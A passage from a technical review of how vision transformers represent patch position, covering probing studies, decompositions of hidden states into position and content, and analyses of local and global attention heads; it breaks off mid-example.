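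One check in the same paper cannot separate the position signal from the usual layout of photographs, though it seems to rule out clues from content. The check subtracts the average vector at each position from every token there, and a probe trained on the remainder scores at chance. A linear probe could hardly have scored higher, because once every position has the same average, the best linear classifier under the usual training loss gives all positions equal probability. The averages also contain typical content, such as the look of sky in the top rows, so subtracting them removes content clues along with any position signal.

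### Position in vision-language models

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) tracked information about patch position through the vision encoder and the language model. They studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and InternVL-3.5 8B. At every layer, they trained one linear classifier to predict a patch's row and another to predict its column, using 50,000 ImageNet images, then tested them on another 10,000.

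In both encoders, position is easy to decode in the early layers and largely gone by the last ones. After the small network that converts image tokens into the language model's format, only the four corners still carry a strong position signal. Inside the language model, decoding accuracy starts low, climbs quickly and peaks at layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL.

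Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the language model reconstructs the grid. It receives the image tokens in reading order and has its own position signal for that order. If it can infer where each row ends, it can convert a token's place in the sequence into a row and column. Consistent with this, tokens at the inferred row ends are easier to locate than others. In LLaVA, the grid always has 24 columns, so a token's place in the sequence determines its cell, even if the encoder passes on no position information.

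A shuffling experiment supports the idea that order matters most. When the researchers shuffled all the image tokens entering LLaVA-7B's language model, its score for drawing boxes around objects fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while its score for naming the objects rose slightly, from 58.1% to 62.4%. Any location information left in the encoder's vectors was evidently too weak to override the new order. The vectors may still carry some location information, however, and the row and column classifiers may miss a coarse signal that a coordinate probe would pick up.

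### Reading coordinates

*What DINO saw* tests for this coarser kind of information with a coordinate probe, which is penalised only slightly for a near miss. To avoid clues from content, the researchers use 100 microscope images of materials such as powders and fibres, which have no natural top or bottom. They repeat the test on 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of random noise.

Unusually, the researchers train a new probe for each image, using about 2.5% of its patches, and test it on the rest. The table gives the average R² for the output features. A negative value means the probe does worse than always guessing the average position.

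| Model | Microscopy | Textures | Noise | Position signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-supervised* | | | | |
| DINOv3-S+ | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | RoPE |
| DINOv2-S | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 | Learned |
| MAE-B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Learned |
| DINOv2-B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 | Learned |
| DINO-B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 | Learned |
| DINO-S | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 | Learned |
| *Supervised* | | | | |
| Segment Anything | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 | Learned |
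| DeiT-B | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 | Learned |
| CLIP-B | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 | Learned |
| EVA02-B | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 | RoPE |
| ViT-B (ImageNet-1k) | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 | Learned |

Probes predict patch coordinates with high R² for models in the DINO family and the masked autoencoder, but R² is close to zero for classifiers and CLIP. As a control, the researchers had the probes predict random values instead of coordinates. R² was low for all the models they tried, so the high scores are not a by-product of flexible probes.

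In DINOv2, some individual channels (entries of the feature vector) rise or fall steadily across the image, whatever the image shows. Fel and colleagues found that three of the 32,000 features in their sparse autoencoder are active throughout the dataset, and that these three indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

*What DINO saw* also measures how strongly each channel correlates with position at every layer. In DINOv2, many channels correlate with position at the start, but the correlations weaken with depth, while in DINOv3 they grow stronger. The researchers attribute the difference to the encodings, since only DINOv3 receives a position signal in every layer. Yet a probe that uses all of DINOv2's channels together can still recover coarse position throughout the network, with R² roughly constant from layer to layer.

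### Why the two kinds of probe disagree

A probe can estimate a patch's coordinates well but still too imprecisely to identify its cell. On a 14 × 14 grid, the row numbers have a variance of 16.25. An R² of 0.86 leaves 14% of that variance unexplained, or about 2.3, which means a typical error of 1.5 patches. To identify the right cell, the probe must be within half a patch on both axes. If its errors are normally distributed, that happens only about 7% of the time, and an R² of 0.97 raises this to only about 28%. A probe can therefore fail to identify the exact cell in DINOv2 after layer 8 and still estimate useful coordinates through the last layer.

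An exact-position probe can succeed even if neighbouring cells have dissimilar codes, because it is trained on every cell and needs only a distinct code for each. When Mannes and colleagues assigned the position vectors to the wrong patches, this probe still scored about 100% at block 2. The coordinate probe in *What DINO saw* has to predict positions left out of its training, which it can do only if the features change in an orderly way across the image.

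The regression also has very little training data. The microscope images are 600 to 800 pixels wide, so with DINOv2's 14-pixel patches, 2.5% of an image's patches is roughly 45 to 80 examples, while each DINOv2-S vector has 384 numbers. With fewer examples than inputs, a regression will find position reliably only if position is one of the stronger patterns in the features. An exact-position probe trained on a million tokens can detect much weaker patterns.

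This helps explain why DINOv2 and a supervised ViT both allow about 20% exact-cell accuracy in their deepest layers but have output R² values of 0.76 and 0.07, respectively. The supervised model may well keep traces of position that are too faint or irregular for a probe trained on a few dozen patches. The problem disappears in early layers. At block 2, a regression that Mannes and colleagues fitted across many images reaches an R² of at least 0.97 for both rows and columns in all four of their absolute models.

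Training and testing a probe on the same image also raises its score, because part of the relationship between features and coordinates is specific to that image. In *What DINO saw*, a probe trained on DINOv2-S features from one microscope image has an R² of 0.80 on the same image, 0.59 on another microscope image and 0.49 on a texture. The probe keeps more than half of its score even on the texture, so the features contain a coordinate that is shared across images but shifts with content.

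### Training objective or encoding

In the R² table, whether training used labels or captions predicts how much location reaches the output much better than the position encoding does. DINOv3 and EVA02 both use RoPE, but they score 0.97 and 0.09, respectively. Among models with learned embeddings, scores range from 0.07 to 0.86.

Segment Anything is the exception. Its encoder was first trained as a masked autoencoder and then on labelled object outlines. Its high score could be left over from the first stage or could come from the second, which requires a precise prediction at every location. *What DINO saw* does not rule out either explanation. The second would fit the way image classifiers are trained, since their loss depends on a single summary of the whole image.

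The sharpness-aware model complicates this account, because it learned from ordinary class labels and yet a probe near the end of the network can still identify a patch's exact cell with 91.3% accuracy. It might still score low on the within-image coordinate probe, which nobody has run on it. The safest reading for now is that the encoding determines where in the network position first appears, while the whole training recipe determines how much positional information remains.

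### Tokens that keep or lose their place

Earlier studies examined the related question of whether a deep patch token still describes its own part of the image. Raghu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared tokens with a measure of representational similarity and concluded that ViTs stay strongly local throughout. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agreed about every layer except the last. In a middle layer of ViT-B/16, for example, a unit that responds to gravel is active on the gravel patches of a photograph but not on the lizard. In the last layer, a unit that responds to shopping carts is active almost evenly across the picture.

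To test the last layer, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier that normally reads the class token and applied it to single patch tokens without retraining. It was right 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 84.2% for the class token, so nearly every patch token had gained information about the whole image. The researchers suggest that the last layer discards spatial information, but a token can gain information about the whole image without losing its own location. Their result is still a reason to expect different scores before and after the final block, which matters when comparing the 8.1% for a supervised ViT with the R² of 0.07.

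Some tokens lose position information earlier. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that large ViTs such as DINOv2 turn a few background patches into tokens with unusually long vectors and use them to store information about the whole image. A linear probe locates these high-norm tokens less accurately than ordinary patches. Registers are extra tokens that the network can use to store this information instead. The DINOv2 models in the three recent studies all have registers, so high-norm patches are unlikely to explain the drop after layer 8.

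High-norm tokens also seem to matter little for locating objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced them, about 1% of the image tokens in LLaVA-7B, with an average vector. The localization score fell only from 35.3% to 35.1%.

### Readable position and useful position

None of these scores shows whether later layers use the position that a probe finds. In a ViT-B with both learned embeddings and RoPE, Mannes and colleagues found that switching off the rotations slightly improved the exact-position probe at block 4 but cut the model's classification accuracy by more than half. The probe could still read each patch's location from the learned embeddings, but those embeddings alone were not enough for the classifier.

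## The geometry of position inside the network

A probe score measures how well a linear map can recover position at some depth, but not how the network arranges the codes for different patches. Neighbouring patches could have similar codes, or the codes could be unrelated. Mannes and colleagues distinguish these cases with the similarity-distance correlation (SSDC), the rank correlation between how similar two patch tokens are and how close the patches lie on the grid. In their supervised ViT-B/16, SSDC at block 2 was 0.76 on shuffled images. It fell to 0.01 when they assigned the learned position vectors to the wrong patches, even though a probe could still identify every patch's grid cell.

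To see the arrangement directly, researchers average the hidden states at each position over many images. Most of what is specific to one image cancels out, and they can plot what remains.

### Splitting each token into three parts

In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, the hidden state h of the patch at position p in image x is a sum of three parts:

h(x, p) = g + s(p) + c(x, p)

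- g, the global mean, is the average of h over all images and positions.
- s(p), the position part, is the average of h(x, p) over images, minus g.
- c(x, p), the remainder, is h(x, p) − g − s(p). The paper treats it as the patch's content.

For example, two images, each split into a 2×2 grid, give eight tokens. The tokens below have two entries each, and their global mean is (5, 3).

| Patch | Image A | Image B | Average | Position part | Remainder in A | Remainder in B |
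|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 4) | (2, 4) | (3, 4) | (−2, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Top right | (7, 5) | (7, 3) | (7, 4) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Bottom left | (2, 3) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Bottom right | (8, 3) | (6, 1) | (7, 2) | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The four position parts form a rectangle. The first entry of each part gives the column, and the second gives the row. If the bottom row had the same averages as the top row, the rectangle would collapse to a line, and the position part would no longer distinguish top from bottom.

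The method comes from research on language models. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split hidden states into a global mean, an average for each position in the sequence, an average for each passage of text, and a residual, as in analysis of variance (ANOVA). They found that the position averages trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, and have an estimated rank of about 8 to 13. The vision version has no separate average for each image, so anything that affects a whole picture, such as darkness or blur, goes into the residual along with the content of individual patches.

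Song and Zhong also found that, in language models, the position averages are nearly perpendicular to the passage averages, with exceptions in the last layer. The orthogonality in the vision paper is weaker and holds for any data, because the remainders at each position average to zero, and so do their dot products with the position part. In the toy example, the top-left dot products are −2 and +2, which average to zero even though position and content share the same two dimensions. The split is therefore not evidence that a network stores them in separate directions.

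### Why a failed linear probe proves little

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* reports that a probe for position scores at chance on what remains after the averages are subtracted. The subtraction guarantees this result, but the remainder can still encode position nonlinearly.

In the toy example, a linear probe misses position information that the remainders still hold. The remainders for the top-left patch always lie on the horizontal axis, those for the top-right patch on the vertical axis, and those for the two bottom patches on opposite diagonals. A probe that could use squares and products of the entries would identify the right patch every time, while the best linear probe is no better than guessing. Something similar could easily happen in a real network. If the tops of photographs tend to be less varied than the middles, remainders will be smaller at the top, and their size will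 partly reveal the row. The researchers would need a nonlinear probe to find out how much position information the remainder still holds.

### A sheet in DINOv2, a line in a supervised ViT

The "dimension" of a position code can mean either how many numbers are needed to specify a position or how many dimensions the position vectors span. A spiral, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but it takes at least two dimensions to draw. Similarly, if each position vector is the sum of a row code and a column code, two numbers are enough to specify it, but on a 14×14 grid the vectors can span up to 26 dimensions after centring, 13 for each axis. Researchers who describe a position code as a sheet may mean either that it varies in two ways or that it is flat.

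*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* compares the position parts of the two models it studies, the supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-B, which both use learned absolute embeddings. At each of the 12 layers, the researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most, and plotted every grid position along the first three of these directions.

In DINOv2, the positions form a roughly flat sheet at every layer, and neighbouring patches stay next to each other. In the supervised ViT, the sheet shrinks nearly to a line by layer 5. The researchers checked the plots from five viewing angles, so the line is not just a sheet seen edge-on.

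Fel and colleagues measured the same DINOv2 model's position code in another way, using one vector for each of the 256 grid positions. They obtained these vectors either by averaging the tokens at each position or by taking the weights of their exact-position probe. The two methods gave similar results, and the team used the probe weights for the rest of the analysis. In early layers, the position vectors span many dimensions. That number falls steadily through the network until the vectors lie close to a plane in the last layers.

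They compare this with two coding schemes from neuroscience. Place cells each respond when an animal is in one location. In axis coding, each dimension varies with a continuous quantity, which here would be the horizontal or vertical coordinate. A network that started with something like place cells and ended with two axes would replace a separate code for each location with a coordinate system.

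This fits the probe results for DINOv2, where exact-cell accuracy drops after layer 8 but coordinates remain readable. But flatness alone would not cause the drop, because a linear classifier can identify the cells of a perfectly flat grid by scoring each one on how close it is to the token. The classifier starts to fail when differences in content move tokens farther than the spacing between cells, and the rank of the position code does not measure these shifts.

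### Dimensions that the plots can hide

The two studies of DINOv2 seem to disagree about its early layers, which look like a sheet in one and have high rank in the other. The studies use different position vectors, but the main reason is probably that the plots show only three components. These can capture the broad shape of the grid while leaving out dozens of smaller directions that distinguish individual cells, so the sheet may be a real but incomplete picture of the early layers.

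Fel and colleagues report the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values measure how far the vectors extend along each independent direction. If two of them are 10 and 9 and fifty more are 1, the stable rank is (100 + 81 + 50)/100, or about 2.3, although the vectors span 52 dimensions. A stable rank near two therefore means that two directions dominate, but the vectors may still extend along many others.

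The same caution applies to the line in the supervised ViT. PCA orders directions by variance, so each direction left out of the plot has less variance than the three shown, but there could be up to 192 of them. In the supervised ViT-B/16 that Mannes and colleagues probed, a linear classifier still identified a patch's exact cell 71% of the time after five blocks. This was probably a different checkpoint, tested on shuffled images, but such accuracy would be surprising if only a single noisy axis carried position. The collapse is better described as one direction becoming dominant, and reporting the variance of each component would show how dominant it is.

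It is also unclear whether training on labels causes the collapse, because the comparison has one model of each kind, and the two differ in training data and patch size as well as objective. The classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimization keeps almost all of its exact position information, so supervision need not erase position. However, its probe score does not measure the shape of its position code.

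### Left, right and bottom

Fel and colleagues found three always-active features in DINOv2's sparse autoencoder, for left, right and bottom, that also suggest a coarse coordinate system. The autoencoder describes each token with only about eight features. Most features are selective, and the rare ones tend to be strong when they appear, but these three appear throughout the dataset at fairly low strength.

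Sparse autoencoders suit properties that are absent from most tokens, such as fur or the edge of a tower. Every patch has a position, so position fits them poorly. They also do not allow negative amounts of a feature, so they need two features to represent a single left-to-right direction, one for each end. This may be why left and right appear separately. For the vertical axis, the amount of "bottom" might be enough.

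Dictionaries trained near the input of other ViTs look different, with about 20 features that mostly mark narrow bands of rows or columns. This would fit a change from separate locations to broad axes, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and dictionary sizes differ.

### Smooth maps after removing position

Pictures of DINOv2's features often show smooth patches of colour that follow the outlines of objects. To make these pictures, researchers run PCA on the tokens of a single image and display the first three components as red, green and blue. Position also varies smoothly across an image, so it might cause the smoothness.

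Fel and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. On average, the position directions line up with roughly the third to fifth principal components of an image, not the first two, which account for more of the variation between its patches. They also removed the directions the position classifier uses and ran PCA again. In the example they show, a photograph of a rabbit, the map still changes smoothly and follows the animal's outline.

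The removal may be incomplete, because a newly trained classifier could still find position information outside the directions that the first classifier used. And if the researchers removed everything spanned by all 256 weight vectors, they could have removed a good deal of image content too. The evidence for smoothness is also a picture, with no score to compare before and after the removal.

Even so, the main conclusion is probably right, because photographs are themselves smooth. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) measured SSDC in small ViTs with no position signal. Even before training, SSDC was between 0.57 and 0.64 on ordinary images, because nearby patches tend to look alike. In trained models without a position signal, it fell to almost zero when Mannes shuffled the patches.

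The same result weakens a larger argument that Fel and colleagues base on the smooth maps. They propose that each token is a sum of mixtures, each made from a few reference points. For example, one mixture might represent the kind of animal and another its place in the image. They present their evidence as preliminary. The maps stay smooth after position is removed, which is compatible with their proposal, but we would also expect this from the layout of photographs.

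### Typical content in the position part

The layout of photographs is a problem for the position part too. The averages keep typical content, such as sky at the top or a subject in the middle, so the position part could vary across the grid even in a ViT with no position signal.

This affects how to interpret the supervised ViT's line. A classifier's middle layers might separate object from background more and more strongly, so that the averages differ mainly between the centre of the grid and its edge. The line would then reflect growth in typical content rather than a shrinking position signal. Computing the averages on shuffled images would test this, since every position would have the same typical content, but *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* uses only unshuffled images.

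Mannes and colleagues found direct evidence, at least near the input, that position averages carry structure that later layers preserve. They ran a supervised ViT on shuffled images, replaced the output of the first block's MLP, and measured SSDC after block 4. SSDC was 0.715 with outputs from the same image in its normal order, 0.732 with outputs from a different image, and 0.56 with the dataset average, which contains no individual image. It was only 0.260 with outputs from the same image whose positions had been mixed up.

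So most of the grid structure survives when only an average replaces the original output. That average may still include typical content, and the test covers only the first five blocks. By about that depth, the supervised model's sheet has shrunk to a line.

### The link to holistic shape

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* connects DINOv2's sheet to its ability to recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence for that ability in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of images in which both images use the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it identifies both images correctly from nine categories, so guessing succeeds about 1.2% of the time.

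DINOv2-B scores 61.1% on this test and a supervised ViT-B/16 scores 23.6%. Both images contain the same pieces, so a model must use something about their arrangement to succeed. A well-preserved grid plausibly helps.

Doshi and colleagues looked for the mechanism by restricting attention in one block at a time. DINOv2's score on the anagrams dropped sharply when patches in a middle block could attend only to neighbours one or two steps away. Blocking attention to those neighbours instead made little difference. The supervised ViT depended less on distant patches. These experiments show that DINOv2 needs long-range attention to solve the anagrams, but they do not reveal the shape of its position code.

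*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* also examines how patch content changes between layers, using the remainder left after subtracting the global mean and the position part from the hidden state. In DINOv2, the remainders from early and late layers are much less alike than the full hidden states are. In the supervised ViT, the remainders stay highly correlated, and comparing them gives a similar result to comparing the full states. The researchers infer that DINOv2 gradually enriches each patch's content with information from the rest of the object, while a stable position code keeps the layers similar overall. But a global mean that stays similar from layer to layer could produce some of the same effect, because it is removed along with the position part. A low correlation also shows only that content has changed, not that it has become richer.

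The researchers believe that preserving the grid while content develops underlies holistic shape processing. This is still a hypothesis, because they studied only two models and did not intervene on either. One reason for doubt is that a SigLIP ViT-B/16 scores 77.8% on the anagrams, well above DINOv2. SigLIP learns from captions, as does CLIP, whose output features had almost no readable coordinates. SigLIP may still have a good sheet in its middle layers, but if it does not, a preserved grid cannot be necessary for this kind of recognition. A more direct test would be to flatten DINOv2's sheet in the middle layers, leave everything else in place, and see whether its anagram score falls.

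## Local and global attention heads

Attention is the only operation in a ViT that moves information between patches, so the distance over which a head attends limits how it can use position. Some heads take nearly all their information from the query patch and its neighbours, while others draw on the whole image. Researchers have measured this distance since the first ViT paper, but a large distance can be interpreted in several ways.

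### Mean attention distance

The usual measure is the average distance between a query patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. For N patches:

D = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij · d_ij

A_ij is the attention weight that query patch i gives to patch j, and d_ij is the distance between them. The class token has no place on the grid, so *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) leaves it out and rescales the other weights to sum to one. Researchers then average D over many images.

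If a head spreads its attention evenly over a square image, D is the average distance between two random points in the square, about 0.52 times the side. For an image 224 pixels wide, D is about 117 pixels. The table compares this with other simple heads on a 14×14 grid, ignoring edge patches that lack some neighbours.

| What each patch attends to | D in pixels |
|---|---|
| Only itself | 0 |
| The patch to its left | 16 |
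| Itself and its eight neighbours, equally | 17 |
| Itself for half the weight, all patches equally for the rest | 58 |
| The centre of the image | 86 |
| All patches equally | 117 |

A head with D near 117 may be unselective rather than focused on distant patches. A head that always attends to the centre has a lower D than one that spreads its attention evenly, but it is not more local in any useful sense. Santiago Toledo and Martínez therefore also measure the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few patches and high when it spreads its attention widely.

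Papers report attention distance on different scales. Attention spread evenly across the image has a distance of about 117 pixels, 0.52 if the image's sides have length 1, and 0.42 on the 8×8 grid of Santiago Toledo and Martínez, who divide by the grid's diagonal.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head attends, using 128 images and a ViT with 16 heads per layer. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended only to small regions near the query. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely. Local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, which process the image with a convolutional network first, so the researchers suggest that local heads do a similar job to early convolutional layers.

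### Training data and local heads

Raghu and colleagues found the same mixture in the two lowest layers of ViTs trained on about 300 million images. All the heads in the two highest layers were global. When they trained the large models ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models classified images much less accurately. *ViT-P* (2022) also reports that local heads disappear as the pre-training dataset shrinks.

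Raghu and colleagues also compared the heads of the first block with the early layers of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. The most local heads produced output most similar to the ResNet's, and the similarity fell steadily as the researchers included more global heads. They concluded that using local information early is probably important for good performance. But their large models had too little training data overall, which could have caused both the missing local heads and the low accuracy.

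Local attention can also develop from training on ImageNet alone. In *ConViT*, d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021) tracked a version of D in DeiT-S, a small ViT, over 300 epochs of training. In the first few epochs, the average distance fell in every layer. It then stayed low in the lower layers and gradually rose again in the upper ones. DeiT-S is much smaller than ViT-L/16 and uses much stronger data augmentation. Either difference could explain why its attention became local with so little data.

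Santiago Toledo and Martínez tested augmentation directly. They trained a ViT with 2.4 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using every combination of three techniques. AutoAugment changes the colours and geometry of an image. Label smoothing makes the target labels less certain. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The table gives the D of the most local head in each model, on the scale where evenly spread attention has a D of 0.42.

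| Other techniques | Without CutMix | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.021 |
| AutoAugment | 0.254 | 0.009 |
| Label smoothing | 0.315 | 0.024 |
| Both | 0.210 | 0.008 |

The difference clearly comes from CutMix. The proposed explanation is that CutMix forces the model to classify from parts of an image, so early layers learn to extract information from small neighbourhoods. The measured distances fit only part of this explanation. On this scale, the nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.101, so a head with D = 0.008 must put at least 92% of its attention on the query patch. Such a head keeps patches from the two mixed images separate, but unlike a convolution, it hardly combines a patch with its neighbours.

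The effect was also much weaker on the other two datasets. With all three techniques, the lowest D on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.317 to 0.199. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the researchers used random colour changes instead of AutoAugment, it fell from 0.301 to 0.244. Even the most local heads therefore reached about two patches away on average. The researchers trained each model only once, but their results show that local heads depend on more than the amount of data, and that accuracy can rise without them. On CIFAR-100, adding either AutoAugment or CutMix alone raised accuracy from 48.5% to about 55%, but only CutMix produced a strongly local head.

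### Offset heads

D is the same for a head that attends to the left-hand neighbour and one that attends equally to all the nearest patches. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) made this difference visible by shifting each patch's attention map so that the query was always in the centre, then averaging the maps over 5,000 images. They applied this method to ViT-B/16 models trained in six ways: with labels, with captions (CLIP), by self-supervised comparison of image views (DINO and MoCo v3), and by reconstructing hidden content (MAE and BEiT).

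The averaged maps show several kinds of local head. Strict local heads attend almost entirely to the query patch, and soft local heads attend to a wider area around it. Axial heads attend to part of the query's row, column or both. Offset heads attend to a position a fixed distance from the query, such as the patch directly above it.

Offset heads are useful because they preserve direction. A soft local head has a symmetrical pattern, so it can indicate that an eye is close to a beak but not which is on the left. Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in all six models and in a wider set of 20 models with different sizes and patch sizes. A few of the larger models in that set had diagonal offset heads. In models trained with labels, captions or comparisons between views, offset heads usually appeared only in the first three to six layers. The reconstruction models also had them in deeper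 layers.

The researchers believe that ViTs need offset heads. They found these heads in every model, which makes the claim plausible, but they did not remove any to see what would fail. Averaging attention maps across images also favours heads whose pattern is the same for every image. A head that follows content, such as one that links patches of fur wherever they are, would look diffuse in the averaged map.

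### How the training objective affects reach

Walmer and colleagues found that the average D starts fairly high in all six of their main models, then dips around layers 3 to 6. It then rises again in the models trained with labels, captions or comparisons between views, whose last layers have only global heads. MAE and BEiT have both local and global heads through the last layer, probably because they have to reconstruct every part of the image.

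The early dip seems to contradict the progression from local to global that earlier studies described. The results may differ partly because Raghu and colleagues plotted only the two lowest and two highest layers, so a dip in between would not have shown up. The models also differ in size and training data.

The late global heads do not all behave alike. In the models trained with labels or captions, the later attention maps concentrate on a few scattered patches, and the pattern is much the same in many heads and layers. These patches have no obvious spatial meaning and change from image to image. They may be related to the high-norm background tokens that some ViTs use to store information about the whole image. A head that attends to these patches has a large D because they are far from most queries, even if distance plays no role in the computation.

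*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM. MoCo uses contrastive learning, in which the network learns to match two altered views of an image and distinguish them from views of other images. SimMIM learns by reconstructing masked patches. In the later layers, MoCo's heads had a much larger D than SimMIM's. But MoCo's attention maps looked almost identical for every query, usually following the outline of the main object, whereas SimMIM's changed with the query.

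To measure this, Park and colleagues treated the query patch q and the attended patch k as random variables and calculated their normalised mutual information:

I(q, k) / √(H(q) H(k))

I is the mutual information and H is the entropy. The value is 0 if every query has the same attention map and 1 if each query attends to a single patch of its own. In the later layers, it was much lower for MoCo than for SimMIM. The researchers report that DINO, which is also contrastive, behaves consistently with MoCo, and that MAE and BEiT, which also use masked training, behave consistently with SimMIM. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives the same contrast theoretically, showing that masked training produces diverse attention patterns while contrastive training makes them collapse to global ones.

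In MoCo, then, all patches receive nearly the same summary of the object, so a large D does not mean that each patch retrieves information from specific distant patches. Park and colleagues found that MoCo's last attention layer moves all the tokens of an image in nearly the same direction, which does little to separate them. They argue that this makes contrastive models less suited to tasks that need a prediction for every patch, such as object detection.

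Information about each patch's position can remain after this process, because adding the same vector to all tokens leaves the differences between them unchanged, including those due to position. This may help explain why a linear probe can recover coordinates from DINO's output features.

### Attention as convolution

Local heads raise the question of whether attention can reproduce a convolution exactly. A 3×3 convolution multiplies each of nine nearby inputs by a separate matrix and adds the results. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, prove that one attention layer can do this for any K×K kernel if it has K² heads and a suitable relative encoding. They treat each pixel as a token. The proof constructs the layer as follows, with δ for the offset from the query to a key:

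1. Assign one head to each of the K² offsets in the kernel. Let Δ be the offset for a given head, such as one pixel to the left.
2. Set the ordinary query and key matrices to zero, so that image content has no effect on the attention scores.
3. Encode each offset by three numbers, r = (|δ|², δ₁, δ₂).
4. Give the head the vector v = −α(1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂), where α is a positive number, and use v · r as the attention score.
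5. Choose the head's value and output matrices so that their product is the convolution's matrix for offset Δ.

The score in step 4 works out as:

v · r = −α(|δ|² − 2Δ·δ) = −α|δ − Δ|² + α|Δ|²

The last term is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining score is highest at δ = Δ and falls with the squared distance from Δ. The chosen pixel receives about 32% of the attention with α = 1 and 99.98% with α = 10. As α grows, this share approaches 100%, and the head copies the value from exactly one offset. The sum over all the heads is then the convolution. At the border, the image needs zero padding because some of the chosen pixels would otherwise not exist.

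The theorem needs some adjustment for ViTs, whose tokens are patches. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends it to pixel convolutions that cross patch boundaries. If the kernel is less than twice as wide as a patch, every pixel the convolution needs lies in the query patch or one of its eight neighbours. Nine heads are therefore enough, even for a 5×5 kernel, which would need 25 heads if each token were a single pixel. Li and colleagues also prove that eight heads are too few for some kernels.

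ViT-B has 12 heads per layer, which is enough for nine patches, but the heads are too narrow to copy those patches completely. The proof requires each head to be at least as wide as the whole token, and ViT-B's heads have 64 numbers for a token of 768. The construction also needs a part of the score that depends only on position, which absolute embeddings do not provide because they mix position with content before attention begins. Rotary encoding would need a different construction too, because it acts through the queries and keys that step 2 sets to zero. Such models may still be able to perform convolutions, but the theorem does not cover them.

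The theorem shows what attention can do with suitable weights. It does not show that training finds those weights or that a trained local head works like part of a convolution. A head that attends to a fixed offset resembles one head of the construction, but a 3×3 convolution would need heads for all nine offsets in the same layer, and their attention could not depend on content.

To look for the pattern in trained models, Cordonnier and colleagues trained a model with six attention layers of nine heads each on CIFAR-10, starting the heads at random offsets. After training, the heads in one middle layer had spread out into a grid around the query pixel. Heads in the first two layers attended close to the query, and heads in deeper layers attended farther away. The model reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as a ResNet-18.

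The convolutional pattern is easy to find in this model because its heads can attend only to a round area at a fixed offset, whatever the image contains. Similar patterns appeared with a freely learned relative encoding, which is better evidence. But these models processed tiny images at nearly pixel resolution, and their behaviour may not carry over to a ViT with large patches and absolute embeddings.

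D'Ascoli and colleagues' ConViT model allows each head to move away from this starting point. In the first 10 of its 12 layers, each head computes one attention map from content and another from relative position, then mixes them in proportions set by a learned gate. The position maps start out as in the convolution construction, and every gate initially puts 73% of the weight on position. After training on ImageNet, the weight on position had fallen to about zero on average in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in layers 1 to 5 still relied heavily on position.

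Convolutional initialization helped most when data were scarce. With a tenth of ImageNet, ConViT-S reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for DeiT-S. With the full dataset, the gap was only 1.5 points. A head with a closed gate can still use position through its "content" map, because ConViT also adds learned absolute embeddings to its patches. The paper reports that the model relies on these embeddings much less than DeiT does.

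### Content and position in attention scores

An ordinary ViT has no gate separating content from position. A head could attend to a nearby patch because it is nearby or because it looks similar, and neighbouring patches often look similar. To distinguish these causes, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* splits the attention score. It first divides each token into a global mean, a position part and a remainder treated as content.

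The next step uses the product of a head's query and key matrices, W = W_Q W_Kᵀ. The singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of simple pieces called modes. Each mode has a direction u for queries, a direction v for keys and a strength σ. For query token h_i and key token h_j, the score before scaling is:

h_iᵀ W h_j = Σ_m σ_m (h_i · u_m)(h_j · v_m)

A ViT-B head has 64 modes. Each contributes strongly to the attention score when the query aligns with its vector u and the key aligns with its vector v. Because each token is a sum of parts, each mode's contribution splits into products of those parts, such as content with content or position with content.

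In a hypothetical example that leaves out the global mean, a mode has σ = 2. The query's content has a dot product of 3 with u, and its position part has a dot product of 1 with u. The key's content has a dot product of 2 with v, and its position part has a dot product of −1 with v.

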